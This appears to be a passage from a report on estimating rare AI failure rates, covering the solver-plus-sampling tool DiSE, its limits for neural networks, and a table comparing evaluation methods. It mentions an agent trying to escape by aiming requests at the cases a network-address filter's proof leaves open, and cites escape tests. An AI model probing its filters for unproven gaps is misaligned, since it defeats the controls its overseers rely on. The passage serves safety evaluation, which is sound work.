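For ordinary software, a developer can sometimes prove that most inputs are safe and test only the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) presents a tool, DiSE, that does this. DiSE uses a solver, a program that proves or disproves logical statements, to find groups of inputs for which the software always behaves correctly. It then samples from the inputs the solver could not settle.

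One of their examples is a safety monitor that takes a whole number as input. Small numbers are much more common than large ones, and 99.43% of inputs are below 50. The solver proves that the monitor works for all of these, so DiSE samples only from the other 0.57%. If 3,000 tests there produced no failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% for those inputs and

0.001 × 0.0057 = 5.7 × 10⁻⁶

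for all inputs. Sampling from all inputs would take about 526,000 tests to give the same bound. DiSE uses a more complicated bound that stays valid whenever the developer stops testing. In Ray and Thakkar's experiments on programs with rare, concentrated failures, it needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

The tool works on deterministic programs whose inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, and its solver handles only simple arithmetic on them. A large neural network computes its output through billions of operations, and no short rule like "the input is below 50" separates its safe prompts from its dangerous ones. The exact method Levy and Perl describe took hours even for collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons. A solver would probably be unable to determine whether most prompts are safe, leaving almost all of them unclassified, and the developer would have to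 return to ordinary sampling. He and his colleagues also consider it impractical to prove that complex AI systems are safe in every situation, and recommend proving instead that the remaining risk is below a threshold.

DiSE also requires knowing how common each input is, and it assumes that the numbers making up an input vary independently. But the words in a prompt depend on one another, and nobody knows exactly what future users will write. If 5.7% of the monitor's inputs were 50 or above, instead of the assumed 0.57%, the bound would be ten times too low.

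The approach may be more useful for the ordinary code around an agent, such as a filter that decides which internet addresses it can contact. A solver might prove that the filter handles nearly all requests correctly. But the agent chooses the requests, and an agent trying to escape may concentrate on the few that the solver could not settle. He and colleagues suggest assuming a reasonable worst case for anything that responds to the system's behaviour. For the filter, that would mean assuming that every request is one the solver could not settle, so a proof would help only if it covered every request.

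### Comparing the methods

The table shows how much testing each example above used. The rates are for different kinds of event, so the figures indicate the scale of each method but do not rank the methods.

| Method | Testing in the example | Assumption that replaces missing incidents | How far developers can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from risky queries | 100 to 1,000 queries, to forecast up to 500,000 | The trend continues, and future queries come from the same source | Up to the largest set of queries they can run |
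| Importance sampling | 500 answers, for a rate of 1 in 10,000 | The altered model often produces every important kind of harm | Against direct sampling, for the more common harms |
| Extrapolating from activations | 65,536 runs of a tiny model, for rates down to 1 in a billion | A simple description of the activations holds for extreme cases | On models small enough to run billions of times |
| Milestone tests | 40 failed tests, for a 1% limit over 10 or 169 attempts | Success is no more likely in use than from the prepared states | For the milestones that the agent reaches unaided |
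| Near misses | 3 million runs and 300 escape tests, for 1.7 in 10 million | Incidents begin with a precursor, which is no more likely to succeed in use | By checking whether known incidents had precursors |
| Solver and sampling | 3,000 tests, for about 6 in a million | The developer knows how common each input is | Against logs of real inputs |

Milestone tests, DiSE and the near-miss calculation give true upper bounds if their assumptions hold. The other methods mainly give estimates, so a developer would need to add a margin before comparing them with a threshold.

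A regulator could set the margin by checking a method's past results. Suppose a developer multiplies its estimates by some factor and claims that the result is at least as high as the true rate in 95% of cases. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need 59 independent checks without a failure, the same number as in the reactor simulations. Each check requires a rate that the developer can also measure directly. At one incident in 100,000 runs, a million runs would produce about ten incidents, so 59 checks would take 59 million runs, far more than the 3 million needed to test one agent directly for a rate of one in a million. The checks would be worthwhile only if their results also applied to other agents or to much lower rates.

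A method that estimates rates of one in 100,000 accurately may not do so for rates of one in ten million. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, the errors grew as the tokens became rarer. The older activation method overestimated by more, which would delay the deployment of some safe systems. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, which would meet any threshold.
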